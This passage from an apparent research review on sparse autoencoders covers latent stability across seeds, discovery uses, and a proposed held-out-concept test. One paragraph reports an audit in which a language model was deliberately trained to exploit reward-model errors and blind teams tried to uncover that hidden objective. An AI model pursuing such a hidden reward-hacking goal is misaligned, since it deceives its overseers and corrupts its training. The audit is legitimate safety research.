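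In a smaller model, Pythia-160M, 42% of latents matched between two dictionaries. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these were easy to interpret, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Each training run therefore misses some interpretable patterns that another would find. The overlap fell when the dictionaries had more latents or used more of them at once, and rose with longer training. The same caution applies to the similarity scores for new latents in the experiments on adapting a dictionary.

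Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a way to measure this for each latent. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed, and computed

reappearance rate = other dictionaries with a match / other dictionaries trained

The average was about 0.75, which is much higher than in the Llama experiment. GPT-2 is a smaller model, the dictionaries had fewer latents, and the team compared only decoder directions. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every dictionary or almost none.

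The unstable latents mattered less to the model. Removing them harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction much less than removing stable ones, even though four times as many were removed to allow for their lower frequency. They also tended to respond to fragments of text. The word "substring" occurred in 38.9% of their descriptions and in 11.3% of the stable latents' descriptions. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

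Unstable latents do capture some structure, however. Together, they cover much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divides that region differently. A latent with no match in other runs may therefore be another way of dividing something that every dictionary contains.

Gerasimov and colleagues' measure would work as a baseline for novelty, although they did not study guided dictionaries. Researchers could train 20 guided dictionaries and 20 general ones, all with different seeds, and then check which of them contain a match for a latent from one more guided dictionary. If 18 of the guided dictionaries and only one of the general ones have a match, the guidance probably produced the latent. If only one of each does, the latent is probably an accident of its training run. If nearly all of both sets do, the latent is real but does not depend on the guidance.

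Filtering latents by stability would tend to remove rare concepts first, because unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues built new dictionaries from the most stable latents of several runs and kept nearly all the explained variance, but losing a rare concept barely changes explained variance. Training on specialist text could help, because a concept that is frequent in the training text is more likely to reappear from run to run.

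### Discoveries so far

*Position* argues that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to working with known ones. In the tests where dictionaries lost to simple baselines, such as AxBench and the 113 classification datasets, the researcher supplied the concept and the method had to detect it or steer towards it. In discovery, researchers use the dictionary to find the concept. A dictionary that misses some examples of a concept is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a hypothesis, which researchers can then check against the data without the dictionary.

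One of the paper's main examples used narrow text. Movva and colleagues wanted to find out what makes people click on a headline, so they trained a dictionary on embeddings of headlines, picked the latents that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. They used the click data only to choose among latents the dictionary had already learned, so nobody had specified the concepts. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without a dictionary, such as topic models or asking a language model for ideas, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. A dictionary trained on speeches in the US Congress had latents for criticism of inaction by Congress and for people named Katie or Kathryn.

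Training a dictionary on narrow text therefore doesn't rule out unexpected findings within that subject. These tests did not include a general dictionary of the same size, so they don't show whether the narrow text helped. *Position* also acknowledges the view that the most important problems involve concepts people can already name, in which case finding unexpected ones would matter less.

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* also brings in labels only after training. The team wanted to find the wing markings that distinguish butterfly subspecies that mimic one another. They took each latent's highest strength in every picture and scored how well it separated two subspecies:

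selectivity = 2 × |share of pairs in which the first subspecies is stronger − 0.5|

Each pair contains one picture from each subspecies. A latent that is stronger for the first subspecies in 95% of pairs has a selectivity of 0.9. The high-scoring latents consistently included some that corresponded to markings biologists already use to tell the subspecies apart. These were rediscoveries, and the team leaves the search for unknown traits to future work.

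Anthropic's 2025 hidden-objective audit came closer to a real investigation. Researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then asked four teams who didn't know about this objective to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using sparse autoencoders along with behavioural tests and analysis of the training data. Since the teams could combine methods, their success doesn't measure how much the dictionary contributed.

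Whether a result like this is surprising also depends on the dictionary's training text. If that text includes the documents used to plant an objective, the dictionary has already been steered towards the answer, even if the person reading the latents doesn't know it. To isolate the effect of guidance, an audit could give one group of teams a guided dictionary, another a general dictionary of the same size, and a third no dictionary, with all other tools the same.

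### A held-out-concept test

A cheaper experiment would measure the effect of labels directly. Researchers would start with a list of concepts for which they have reliable labels, choose half at random, and reserve a latent for each. They would keep the labels for the other half out of training. For comparison, they would train an unguided dictionary with the same total number of latents, the same text and the same L0. Then they would count how many hidden concepts each dictionary had recovered, looking only at the free latents in the guided one:

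cost of guidance = (recovered without labels − recovered by free latents) / hidden concepts

Suppose there are 100 hidden concepts, and the unguided dictionary recovers 40 while the free latents recover 34. The measured drop is 6 percentage points. If the free latents recovered more than the unguided dictionary, that would mean the labels had helped them, perhaps by accounting for concepts that would otherwise have competed with the hidden ones. Each recovery rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the team would have to repeat the comparison with different random halves and seeds.

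The butterfly team's paper has a suitable way to count recovered concepts. It treats a class as covered if the best latent for it has an average precision of at least 0.3, meaning that the latent ranks examples of the class well above other examples. On a standard set of labelled scenes, a dictionary trained on other images covered 26.4% of classes, compared with 7.9% for principal component analysis. Switching to a Matryoshka dictionary, which learns to reconstruct activations from nested sets of latents, raised coverage to 40.5%. Because the dictionary's design can have such a large effect, both sides of a held-out test would need to use the same design.

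With thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a hidden concept by chance. Researchers should pick the best latent on one set of examples and score it on another. A dictionary with random directions would show how many chance matches to expect. The comparison also depends on how common the hidden concepts are, since both dictionaries may recover all of them if every one is common and none if every one is extremely rare.

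Reserving 100 latents out of 16,384 takes up only 0.6% of the dictionary, so lost capacity is unlikely to explain a large drop. The added losses are a more likely cause, and leaving them out one at a time would show which is responsible. Training a third dictionary with the same labels randomly reassigned to the wrong passages would separate the effect of the labels' meaning from the effect of adding another loss. It would also help to report related concepts separately, since a label for anger might affect a hidden concept such as contempt much more than one such as chess.

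No one seems to have published a run of this test on language model activations. The trials with two labelled factors come closest in their use of labels, but their scores don't separate out the hidden factors. The tench experiment hides a concept by removing its pictures, so it tests the choice of data and involves no reserved latents. A small version of the test would be easy to set up with the data behind G-SAE. Researchers could reserve latents for 12 of its 24 kinds of private information and look for the other 12 among the free latents. Each hidden concept would change the result by about 8 percentage points, so they would need many random splits to detect a modest drop in how many are found.
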